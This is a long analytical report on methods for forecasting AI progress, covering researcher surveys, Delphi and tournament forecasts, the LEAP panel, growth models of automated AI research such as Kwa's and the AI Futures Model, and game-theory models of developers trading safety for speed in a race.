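A one-off survey can reach thousands of people because it leaves out the discussion and revision. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers by Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues. One milestone in the survey was high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast was a 10 percent chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047. The 50 percent date was thirteen years earlier than in the 2022 survey.

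The team also asked about the full automation of labour, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. The median was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, yet the median for occupations was 69 years later than the median for tasks. The question was about what machines could do, whether or not anyone used them, so it did not cover the economic deployment that Sarma and colleagues suggest full automation also requires. Some people gave the year by which the probability would reach a stated level, and others gave the probability for a stated year. Sarma and colleagues note that such differences in framing can move the estimate for the same milestone by 10 to 15 years.

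Wording also affected estimates of risk. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that 38 to 51 percent of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

The 2047 figure reflects opinion from 2023. AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median for HLMI had moved to 2042 and the median for full automation to 2098. The gap between them narrowed to 56 years, and the researchers who ran the survey are still unsure why it is so large.

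The newer survey drew on people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them. It thinks researchers at frontier companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less, which is a serious gap when forecasting a race between them. The answers were also more than 18 months old when they were published. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, points to one forecast that has already failed badly. The median respondent expected AI to solve an open mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054. AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

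Even in a large survey, the answers depend on the question. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) reports a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers. When respondents could name any concern, only 3 percent put existential risk first, according to Portfolio. AI Impacts' respondents, by contrast, gave a median probability of 10 percent to extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power. A researcher can consistently give both answers, because a 10 percent risk may not be the first worry that comes to mind.

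### Delphi rounds and tournaments

In the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s, experts answer anonymously, read a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and answer again. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) describes an MIT study in which 272 experts from 37 countries went through three rounds in late 2025. They judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10 percent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030.

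Anonymity makes it harder for famous participants to dominate, and written reasons let people correct each other's mistakes. But a group can converge on a wrong answer, and a Delphi study doesn't normally score its members. The MIT results are also hard to combine. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a probability of 10 percent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 percent. If they always occurred together, it would be 10 percent. The experts rated the risks one at a time, so we can't tell from their ratings which figure is closer to the truth.

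Forecasting tournaments score and reward participants for their forecasts. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 people. Some were domain experts and others were superforecasters, people with proven records on earlier forecasting questions. They made individual forecasts, debated in teams and revised their forecasts, with incentives for both accuracy and persuasive arguments. The median expert put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at about 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at about 0.4 percent. Months of debate did little to narrow the gap between the two groups' forecasts.

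Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 in time to use it, so the institute compared the groups on questions that resolved sooner. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025 and finds the two groups about equally accurate overall. This result gives no reason to prefer 3 percent to 0.4 percent. The organisers plan to use questions resolving by 2030 to test whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views on long-term risk (Forecasting Research Institute, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*).

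### Cooke's performance weights

The Delphi and tournament results above treat the members of a group as equals. The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed what he called the classical model to give more weight to experts who have earned it. Alongside the questions of interest, each expert answers seed questions, whose true answers the organisers already know or will soon learn. The expert's weight is proportional to two scores multiplied together:

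weight ∝ calibration × information

Calibration measures how well an expert's quantiles match the true answers to the seed questions. An expert who gives 5, 50 and 95 percent quantiles divides the possible answers to each question into four intervals, which should contain 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent of the true answers. The organisers calculate 2*N* Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*), where *N* is the number of seed questions, and *p* and *s* are the expected and observed shares in each interval. For a well-calibrated expert, this value approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the probability that such an expert would get a value at least this high by chance.

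Information measures how narrow an expert's intervals are. For each question it is Σ *p* ln(*p*/*r*), where *r* is the share of the plausible range that each interval covers, and the organisers average it over the questions. An expert who spreads their estimates over the entire range scores close to zero.

Here are three invented experts who have each answered 20 seed questions. The calibration scores follow from the counts, and the information scores are assumptions:

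| Expert | True answers in each interval | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 8, 10, 1 | 0.97 | 1.0 | 0.97 | 70% |
| B | 3, 7, 8, 2 | 0.27 | 1.5 | 0.40 | 29% |
| C | 4, 6, 6, 4 | 0.006 | 2.0 | 0.012 | 1% |

Expert C gave the narrowest ranges, but 8 of the 20 true answers fell outside them. Calibration scores can differ between experts by factors of hundreds, while information scores usually differ much less, so an expert can't make up for bad calibration by giving narrow ranges. Organisers can also give no weight to experts who score below a minimum calibration score.

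Suitable seed questions are hard to find for AI races. Benchmark scores and company revenues are easy to check, but the calibration test treats each of, say, 20 seed questions as independent evidence. If AI progresses faster than an expert expected, most of that expert's answers may be wrong for the same reason, and the test will count one mistake many times. Skill at predicting benchmarks may also be weak evidence of skill at predicting whether a chief executive will delay a model.

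### The LEAP panel and its record

*Introducing LEAP* describes the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the Forecasting Research Institute's three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Because the organisers question the same people repeatedly, they can see who changes their mind. In spring 2026 they repeated a question from summer 2025 about AI's impact by 2040, using a ten-point scale whose top represents changes as large as the rise of humans. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose by 0.2 points and the superforecasters' by 0.4.

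The eighth wave, in April and May 2026, included a question about AGI. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines it as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median date was 2050, with a 75 percent chance by 2065. Both forecasts leave out the 20 percent chance that most panellists don't agree by then. Multiplying the medians gives roughly a 40 percent chance by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065, so the overall 50 percent date lies between those years.

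Forecasts of what panellists will agree on can be mistaken for forecasts of what will happen. In an earlier wave, the organisers described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked experts what share of panellists would choose each scenario as the best description. They reported the answer for rapid progress, 23 percent, as the chance that it would happen. Someone who was certain of moderate progress, but expected 23 percent of the panel to call it rapid, would have given the same answer. The institute corrected its report after readers objected.

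Todd, who sits on the panel, compared some of its forecasts and others with events:

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Longest METR horizon at 80 percent success, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (median expert) | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
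| Work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's two benchmark forecasts were far too low, though he expected faster progress than most panellists. The METR row suggests one reason. The longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, so a forecast of 3.4 hours by the end of the year implies a doubling about every seven months. That was the long-run rate, but at the newer rate of one doubling every four months, the horizon would pass six hours. Todd himself forecast six hours. He says many of his earlier forecasts fell between the two trends, and that he had not realised that a rise from 2 to 4 percent on a benchmark can represent as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20 percent.

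Forecasts about mathematics were no better. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the panel's first working paper, gives a 60 percent chance that AI would solve or help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters still put the chance of AI solving one that year at 5 percent, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*.

These misses don't prove that LEAP's later dates are also too late. AI capabilities tend to rise together, so the errors may amount to one large mistake about the pace of progress between 2022 and 2026. Forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. Still, a forecast of AGI in 2050 deserves less trust if the same method consistently underestimates capabilities a year ahead. Todd found that AI company leaders' predictions were slightly too early, and that what they expected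 in six months tended to arrive in six to eighteen.

### Conditional questions

A race forecast needs to include the probability that a company will delay deployment for each length of lead, because an overall probability alone can't be recalculated when the expected lead changes. Suppose a forecaster sees a 60 percent chance that the front-runner's lead will be under three months. The forecaster puts the chance of a delay at 10 percent if the lead is that short and 40 percent if it is longer. The overall probability of a delay is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 40, or 22 percent. If news about the rival raises the chance of a short lead to 90 percent, the probability of a delay falls to 13 percent.

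LEAP's recent waves use conditions like these, but they concern the speed of AI progress rather than the lead. In the ninth wave, the median expert gave a 1 percent chance that AI will cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 if progress to 2030 is slow, and a 5 percent chance if it is rapid. The tenth wave, in June and July 2026, applied the same approach to benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports a median forecast of 1.65 million deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if progress is slow, and 500,000 if it is rapid.

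Conditional forecasts are harder to score, because organisers learn nothing about the answer if the condition never comes true. They can also mislead readers who treat them as causal claims. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an opposition party that wins an election because the economy is already bad. The economy may then stay bad after the victory without the winners having caused it. In an AI race, companies with short leads may delay less because they fear losing first place, or because reckless companies tend to have close rivals. If the second explanation is right, slowing the rival to lengthen the lead would not make the front-runner more careful.

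Adding conditions can help to separate the explanations. An organiser could ask about a short lead and a long one for the same company, under the same government and with the same test results. Ten yes-or-no conditions would create 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human panel but feasible for AI forecasters. These systems now match or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a dashboard of risk forecasts from several models, which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in September 2026.

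AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them in about late 2025. In autumn 2026, experts there still considered them worse than top superforecasters. To test causal forecasts, the institute's researchers are using Freeciv, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved position, change one thing and observe what follows. AI forecasters have also underestimated AI progress, and telling them to assume fast timelines doesn't fix this. According to the institute's experts, the models respond by raising every AI-related estimate without working out what would follow from faster progress.

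## Growth models of automated AI research

Growth models estimate how fast AI could progress once it does part of AI research. They represent the process as a feedback loop in which research labour and computing power improve AI software, better software automates more of the research, and the automated work adds to the research labour. The loop can slow because improvements may get harder to find and because extra labour achieves little without extra computing power to run experiments. Modellers are unsure how strong these effects are, so they usually run Monte Carlo simulations, which repeat the calculation many times with inputs drawn from probability distributions.

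### A model with eight parameters

Thomas Kwa of METR published a compact version of the loop in February 2026. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model on which Kwa based it. Three equations describe the loop:

S′ = R × S^(1 − β)

R = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ

f = σ(v × [log(C × S) − log E_hac])

| Symbol | Meaning | Kwa's values |
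|---|---|---|
| S | Software efficiency, or how much AI developers get from the same computing power | Growing 5-fold a year in January 2026 |
| S′ | The rate at which S increases | Calculated |
| R | Research output | Calculated |
| L | Human research labour | Doubles yearly until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
| C | Computing power | Grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then more slowly |
| f | Share of research tasks that AI can do | 25% to 50% in January 2026 |
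| α, ζ | How strongly research output responds to labour (α) and computing power (ζ) | α + ζ is 0.8 to 1, and α is 12% to 35% of that sum |
| β | How quickly software improvements get harder to find | 0.3 to 1 |
| v | How quickly better AI leads to more automation | 1/v is 1.5 to 4.2 |
| E_hac | Effective compute (C × S) at which AI can do half the tasks | Follows from f in January 2026 |
| σ | Logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−x), which keeps f between 0 and 1 | Fixed |

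The term 1/(1 − f) converts the automated fraction of tasks, f, into a speed-up. Suppose a project has 100 equally large tasks and AI can do 25 of them. People then work only on the other 75, so each of those gets 1.33 times as much human labour as before (100/75). At 50 percent automation each remaining task gets twice as much, at 90 percent ten times and at 99 percent a hundred times. Kwa assumes that AI finishes its tasks so fast that nobody waits for them, and that doing more of an automated task never makes up for a slow human one. Computer scientists call this relationship Amdahl's law.

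Research output grows by less than labour does, because α is well below 1. At the middle of Kwa's ranges, α is about 0.21 and ζ about 0.69. At these values, doubling labour raises research output by only 16 percent, and multiplying it by a hundred raises output 2.6-fold. Doubling computing power raises output by 61 percent.

Progress also gets harder as software improves. Dividing the first equation by S gives the growth rate of software efficiency, R × S^−β. With β at 0.65, the middle of its range, software that is ten times as efficient needs 4.5 times as much research output to keep improving at the same percentage rate.

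The last equation gives the amount of automation. Whenever effective compute grows by a factor of e^(1/v), the odds f/(1 − f) grow by a factor of e (about 2.7), enough to take automation from 50 to 73 percent. On Kwa's figures, effective compute was growing 13-fold a year in January 2026 (2.6 × 5). If it kept that pace, the time from 50 to 99 percent automation would be:

| 1/v | Growth in effective compute from 50% to 73% automation | From 50% to 99% | Time from 50% to 99% |
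|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4.5-fold | 1,000-fold | 2.7 years |
| 2.85 | 17-fold | 490,000-fold | 5.1 years |
| 4.2 | 67-fold | 240 million-fold | 7.5 years |

In the full simulations, the median date for 99 percent automation is 2032, and research output by 2035 is 300 to 3,000 times its starting level. Kwa concluded that any reasonable model will predict a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. That is a strong conclusion, given that METR describes the inputs as educated guesses. Nobody can check the model against the past either, because AI automated very little research before 2025.

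Several of Kwa's simplifications make the forecast later. In the model, automation approaches 100 percent but never reaches it, and AI never gets better than people at choosing experiments. Another simplification makes the forecast earlier. The model multiplies labour by computing power, so unlimited computing power would produce unlimited progress even with a fixed staff. Kwa argues that the ratio of labour to computing power changes only 10- to 100-fold in the period that matters, so a more realistic formula would give similar dates.

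### Davidson's model and GATE

Tom Davidson built an earlier model of the loop for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and set out its lessons in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. He started from Bio Anchors, a 2020 forecast by Ajeya Cotra that compared the computing power needed to train human-level AI with that of the human brain. Bio Anchors assumed that algorithms improve at a steady rate. Davidson instead made the rate depend on research spending and on how much of the research AI can do. He used a semi-endogenous growth model from economics, in which progress comes from research but each further gain requires more research.

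His main addition was a measure of the gap between partial and full automation. He guessed that AI able to do all cognitive tasks needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20 percent of them. He expected AI at the 20 percent mark to be speeding up AI research 1.3- to 1.8-fold, and he found that automation shortened the time from there to full automation by a factor of about 2.5. He gave a 25 percent chance that this transition would take less than a year and a 50 percent chance that it would take less than three.

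With Davidson's settings, the model predicted AGI in 2040. According to the AI Futures Project, updating the model with actual progress in computing power and algorithms moves the prediction to the late 2020s or early 2030s. A retrospective quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* attributes the miss to algorithmic progress. Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and the price of computing power, but they expected algorithms to improve by 30 percent a year, and the actual rate was 200 percent. Over five years, algorithms would improve 3.7-fold at the expected rate and 243-fold at the actual rate, so one wrong growth rate can put effective compute off by a factor of 65.

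*GATE* (2025), a model from Epoch AI, also models the rest of the economy. As AI automates work, output rises and investors put some of the proceeds into more computing power, which allows further automation. Adjustment costs limit how quickly they can add computing power. Kwa's model and the AI Futures Model take future computing power as given, so they leave out this investment loop. With median parameters, GATE gives AGI in 2034.

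### The AI Futures Model in three stages

The AI Futures Model tracks coding separately from research taste, because AI may learn to run experiments before it learns to choose good ones. The model uses the same formulas throughout, but the main source of acceleration changes at each milestone.

The first stage ends with an automated coder (AC). The share of coding tasks that AI can do rises with effective compute along an S-shaped curve. The curve's ceiling is slightly above 100 percent, so AI can do every task at some finite level of ability. Research speeds up by less than coding labour grows, for two reasons. Coders working in parallel duplicate and wait for each other's work, so by default the model counts a hundredfold increase in coding labour as only tenfold. The code also has to run on a limited supply of computers, so even infinite coding labour would give a finite speed-up, which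 the model's builders put anywhere between 2-fold and about 200-fold.

In the second stage, from AC to SAR, AI acquires the research taste of the best human. The December 2025 version assumed that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as a median researcher. AI replaces the researchers whose taste it exceeds, starting with the worst, so the company's average taste rises slowly at first and then follows the AI's. If taste kept increasing on the same scale, an AI three times as far above the median as those top researchers are would get 50 times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher. That figure is entirely an extrapolation, because nobody has observed taste at that level.

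The third stage is takeoff. If computing power and coding stay constant and research taste grows in proportion to S^m, the growth rate of software efficiency is proportional to S^(m − β). When m is larger than β, taste improves faster than progress gets harder, and software improves at an ever faster rate. The AI Futures Project calls this a taste-only singularity. It does not happen with the median settings of Eli Lifland, one of the project's forecasters, because each doubling of the research speed-up takes 20 percent longer than the last. The doublings get shorter in 38 percent of the simulations. In the older model behind AI 2027, each doubling took about 30 percent less time than the last.

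If the first doubling takes four months, ten doublings take 13 months when this ratio is 0.7 and almost nine years when it is 1.2. Computing power also grows in the full model, so takeoff can be fast without a taste-only singularity. With Lifland's settings, the December version gave a 26 percent chance that superintelligence would follow an AC within a year and a 43 percent chance that it would do so within three years. He raised the three-year figure to 60 percent by judgement, mainly because the model leaves out AI's help in designing and making chips.

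Only some of the inputs rest on data. METR measures time horizons, companies report revenue, and forecasters can estimate computing power and staff numbers from public information. The estimate of how much research taste varies among humans rests on much thinner evidence, including a survey of 12 people. The project estimated how fast AI's taste improves from how fast AI passed through the human range on other measures. It had to guess how much ability an AC requires.

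### From time horizon to uplift

That guess was the main reason for changing the model in August 2026. Until then, the time horizon determined how much effective compute an AC would need. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explains that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an AC, or whether any finite horizon does. Forecasters also disagree about whether the time horizon doubles faster as AI improves, and Kwa found that this one parameter could move the AC date from 2028 to 2049.

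The project now prefers coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so the simplest version assumes that the excess over 1 grows exponentially:

u(t) = 1 + (u₀ − 1) × 2^(t/d)

Here *u*₀ is uplift today, *t* is the time from now, and *d* is the doubling time of the excess. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an AC. With these values, the excess has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the arrival of an AC in May 2028.

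Uplift is more clearly connected to the milestone than a time horizon is, but it is harder to measure. In Anthropic's staff surveys, it rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, a doubling time of two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to about three and a half months because Claude Mythos Preview was above the company's usual trend. They argue that a constant tendency to exaggerate would not explain such a rapid rise. However, the AI Futures Project notes that the earlier figure was the median among selected heavy users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, while the later one was a geometric mean, so some of the rise may come from the change of method. Starting from an uplift of 1.2, the upper end of METR's experimental estimate, would move the AC to May 2029, though METR thought its estimate was too low.

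The full model allows for changes in staff and computing power and for acceleration as AI automates more of the coding. The project added an anchor based on the leading AI company's revenue, which had risen tenfold for every 15-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Each forecaster chose how to weight time horizon, uplift and revenue, and uplift got the most weight.

The three anchors gave Kokotajlo nearly the same AC date, which made him slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he chose the uncertain parameters for all three. The forecasters tried not to look at results while choosing parameters, but the AI Futures Project admits that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

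### How the forecasts moved

The project's dates refer to different milestones, and comparing an AC date with a SAR date can make a revision look larger or smaller than it was. The April 2025 model predicted a superhuman coder, which is slightly stronger than an AC. These are the two main forecasters' medians:

| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
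| April 2025 | Start of the intelligence explosion (Kokotajlo), superhuman coder (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 | Starting point |
| December 2025 | AC | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | Remodelling |
| April 2026 | AC | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | New evidence |
| August 2026 | AC | November 2027 | January 2030 | New anchors and new evidence |
| August 2026 | SAR | End of 2028 | About 2030 | |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 | New evidence |

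In April 2025, the year in the title of AI 2027 was already earlier than the team's median forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the scenario's writers, says that Kokotajlo's median slipped from 2027 to 2028 while they were working on it. The other writers expected later dates, and the post suggests reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed.

The December revision pushed the forecast for the superhuman coder five years later, mostly because of changes to the model. Two of those years came from assuming that AI helps less with research early on. Limits on experiments added another year, and lower projections of computing power and staff added one more. The last year came from changed parameter estimates, including 0.6 years because time horizons had grown more slowly than the team predicted.

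By April 2026, new measurements were pushing the dates earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) cut the estimated doubling time of the horizon from five and a half months to four (Kokotajlo) and four and a half (Lifland). Impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo also reduced the horizon he thought an AC needs, at 80 percent success, from three years to one. On a simple exponential trend, that change removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months. His AC date moved earlier by about a year and a half, so perhaps a third of the revision came from a new guess about what the measurements mean.

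In August the structure of the model changed a great deal, but the forecast dates changed by only about half a year. Since then, the forecasters have all assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Previously, some had allowed for governments or companies slowing AI down.

METR's investigation inside Anthropic prompted the November revision. From its findings, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. Under Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the August update, the chance of a speedup that large by November had been less than 4 percent. All the forecasters now expected a SAR in 2027, and they gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that a Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) would arrive before 2028.

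Accelerating all progress 1.7-fold requires much more than a 1.7-fold increase in labour. In Kwa's model, with α at 0.21, raising research output 1.7-fold would require about 12 times as much labour, which means automating 92 percent of the tasks. Kwa's range for January was 25 to 50 percent. Either automation advanced very quickly during 2026 or labour matters more than Kwa assumed. With α at the top of its range, the same acceleration would require only 4.5 times as much labour.

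Lifland and colleagues checked their forecast with several methods. Extending the recent growth of AI's research taste in a straight line gave a SAR in July or September 2027, depending on how they treated uncertainty. Extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic had automated gave late 2027, and extending staff reports of uplift gave mid-2028. They also kept only the AI Futures Model simulations in which AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold by November, and got a median of February 2027.

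Filtering simulations works well if the model is right and only its parameters are uncertain. Here it kept a small group of extreme simulations. In a typical one, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. If AI sped up Anthropic's research in a way the model leaves out, those simulations match the evidence for the wrong reason, and the later dates they give are unreliable. Requiring the simulations to also match a smaller speed-up in May gave a later date. The forecasters looked for why their model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

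All of these methods depend heavily on evidence from one company. thezvi thinks the shift towards earlier dates is right but mostly overdue, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their internal pace. On that view, part of the November revision makes up for not believing the companies earlier.

### Exploring policies with the model

The AI Futures Project also uses its model to estimate how much restrictions on computing power would slow AI. In August it added a simulation of the leading developer's training run, so that a software improvement takes effect only after the developer has trained a model with it. The project first needed this simulation for its plan to delay superintelligence until 2040. The change makes the modeled takeoff somewhat slower even without a policy, and it lets the team test policies that leave developers with less computing power. Visitors to the project's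 website can enter their own parameters and see how the forecasts change.

Kwa's equations give a rough estimate of how much a restriction would slow progress. Halving computing power immediately halves effective compute, which sets progress back about three months at 13-fold growth a year. It also reduces research output to 62 percent of what it would have been, so software improves more slowly from then on. Halving the human staff would leave research output at 86 percent. With these guessed exponents, a limit on computing power would slow progress much more than a limit on hiring.

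### From one developer to a race

The AI Futures Model follows a single leading project. To turn a model of this kind into a race model, a forecaster gives each developer its own computing power, staff and starting software, and lets it use only its own AI for research. Developers also learn from each other, so the growth rate of developer *i*'s software needs an extra term:

growth rate of Sᵢ = Rᵢ × Sᵢ^−β + kᵢ × log(S_leader / Sᵢ)

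The first part is the developer's own research. The second is progress copied from the leader, which is larger the further behind the developer is. *k*ᵢ is how quickly the developer copies. Stealing model weights instead raises the thief's software to the leader's level at once, but the thief still has to run and improve it on its own computers.

China's starting gap behind the United States is fairly well known. The AI Futures Project puts it at about seven months on the ECI, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts it at six or seven. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 or 14 months behind if it could not follow American developers. Chinese companies follow them by training on the outputs of American models (distillation) and adopting methods that American companies have already proved, and they can also gain from published research and espionage.

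How much of the follower's progress is copied determines what happens if the leader slows down. Suppose that the leader makes 12 months of progress a year and its rival stays six months behind. The rival could be making nine months of progress a year by itself and copying the other three, or making four and copying eight. These cases look identical until the leader halves its pace:

| Rival's own progress per year | Copied progress per year | Gap before | After the leader halves its pace |
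|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 3 months | 6 months | Rival overtakes after about 17 months |
| 4 months | 8 months | 6 months | Gap shrinks towards 1.5 months |

ChinaTalk's view is closer to the second row. It concludes that restricting American companies' computing power or their use of AI in research would shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it. This assumes China's progress stays slow. If Chinese developers automate their research during the slowdown, their progress will speed up and the first row will become more likely.

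Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, doubts that a slowdown in one country would be enough, mainly because he thinks making the risks of superintelligence very small would take many years. The American lead is much shorter than that, so he expects an international agreement would be necessary. Continuing at full speed might not protect the lead either. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trains a SAR soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the weights.

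## Game-theory models of how competitors trade safety for speed

Growth models can estimate how much of its lead a developer would lose by pausing, but they can't predict whether it will pause while a rival faces the same decision. Game theorists study such decisions by writing down what each competitor can do and how much it values each outcome. They then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no competitor can do better by changing only its own.

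### Lead, enmity and safety

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman proposed a model that much later work builds on. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

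Each team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity toward its rivals. At an enmity of 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the laggard can accept defeat, which is worth (1 − *e*)*s* to it. Or it can overtake by setting its own safety level just below *s* − Δ, which is worth almost *s* − Δ. It accepts defeat if

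(1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*

The leader wants the highest safety level at which it still wins, so it chooses Δ/*e*, or 1 if its lead is larger than the enmity. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. The laggard settles at 1 − *e* times the leader's level. That makes the two scores equal, with ties going to the leader, so the leader would lose if it became any safer. For a lead of 0.2:

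| Enmity | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0% |

In the model, a lead of 1 equals the advantage a team would gain by dropping every precaution. If full precautions take 15 months, a three-month lead, the typical guess at Kokotajlo's talk, is 0.2. If they take only three months, the same lead is 1, and the leader can take full precautions at any level of enmity in the model. A forecaster therefore has to estimate how long precautions take as well as how far ahead the leader is.

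The high chances of disaster come from the assumption that a team with no precautions is certain to cause one. Suppose the chance is only 10 percent. A laggard then risks little by cutting corners, so it overtakes whenever it can. The leader can prevent this only by keeping its safety level no higher than its lead. It chooses a safety level of 0.2 whether enmity is 1 or 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 8 percent either way. Reducing enmity makes no difference until it falls to about 0.02. Armstrong and colleagues use the model to recommend building trust between competitors, but the case for this is much weaker if recklessness is only moderately dangerous.

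### Why more information can raise the danger

Armstrong and colleagues compare three information conditions. They assume that each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ. A high μ means that differences in capability usually matter more than cutting corners. For two teams, their formulas give these results, with every safety level capped at 1:

| What the teams know | Safety level | Disaster risk (*e* = 1, μ = 1) | Disaster risk (*e* = 1, μ = 4) | Disaster risk (*e* = 0.5, μ = 1) |
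|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | μ/(2*e*) | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own (*x*) | *x*/(1 + *e*) | 67% | 8% | 56% |
| Everyone's | Δ/*e* for the leader | 67% | 23% | 42% |

A team that knows nobody's capability, including its own, can't tell whether cutting corners on safety will change who wins, but it knows that doing so makes its own victory more dangerous. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners if it is weak. A team that cuts corners then wins only if both teams are weak, and the chance of that falls in proportion to 1/μ² as μ grows. When both teams know both capabilities, the leader cuts corners if its rival is close behind, and the chance of that falls more slowly, in proportion to 1/μ. Full information is therefore the most dangerous condition when μ is 4. When μ is 1 and enmity is lower, full information is safer than private information, because a leader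 that can see it is far ahead has no reason to cut corners.

Adding teams usually raises the risk. With an enmity of 1 and a μ of 4, going from two teams to five raises it from 0 to 20 percent when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and from 23 to 45 percent when every team knows every team's capability. When each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can reduce the risk if capability matters enough, since a weak team is then less likely to win.

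In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) drop the assumption that the highest score always wins. In their model of two states, a state whose score is higher by *d* wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*md*)), where *m* is what they call decisiveness. An advantage of 0.2 wins 73 percent of the time if *m* is 5 and 98 percent if *m* is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the safety levels of both the leader and the laggard approach those in the derivation above.

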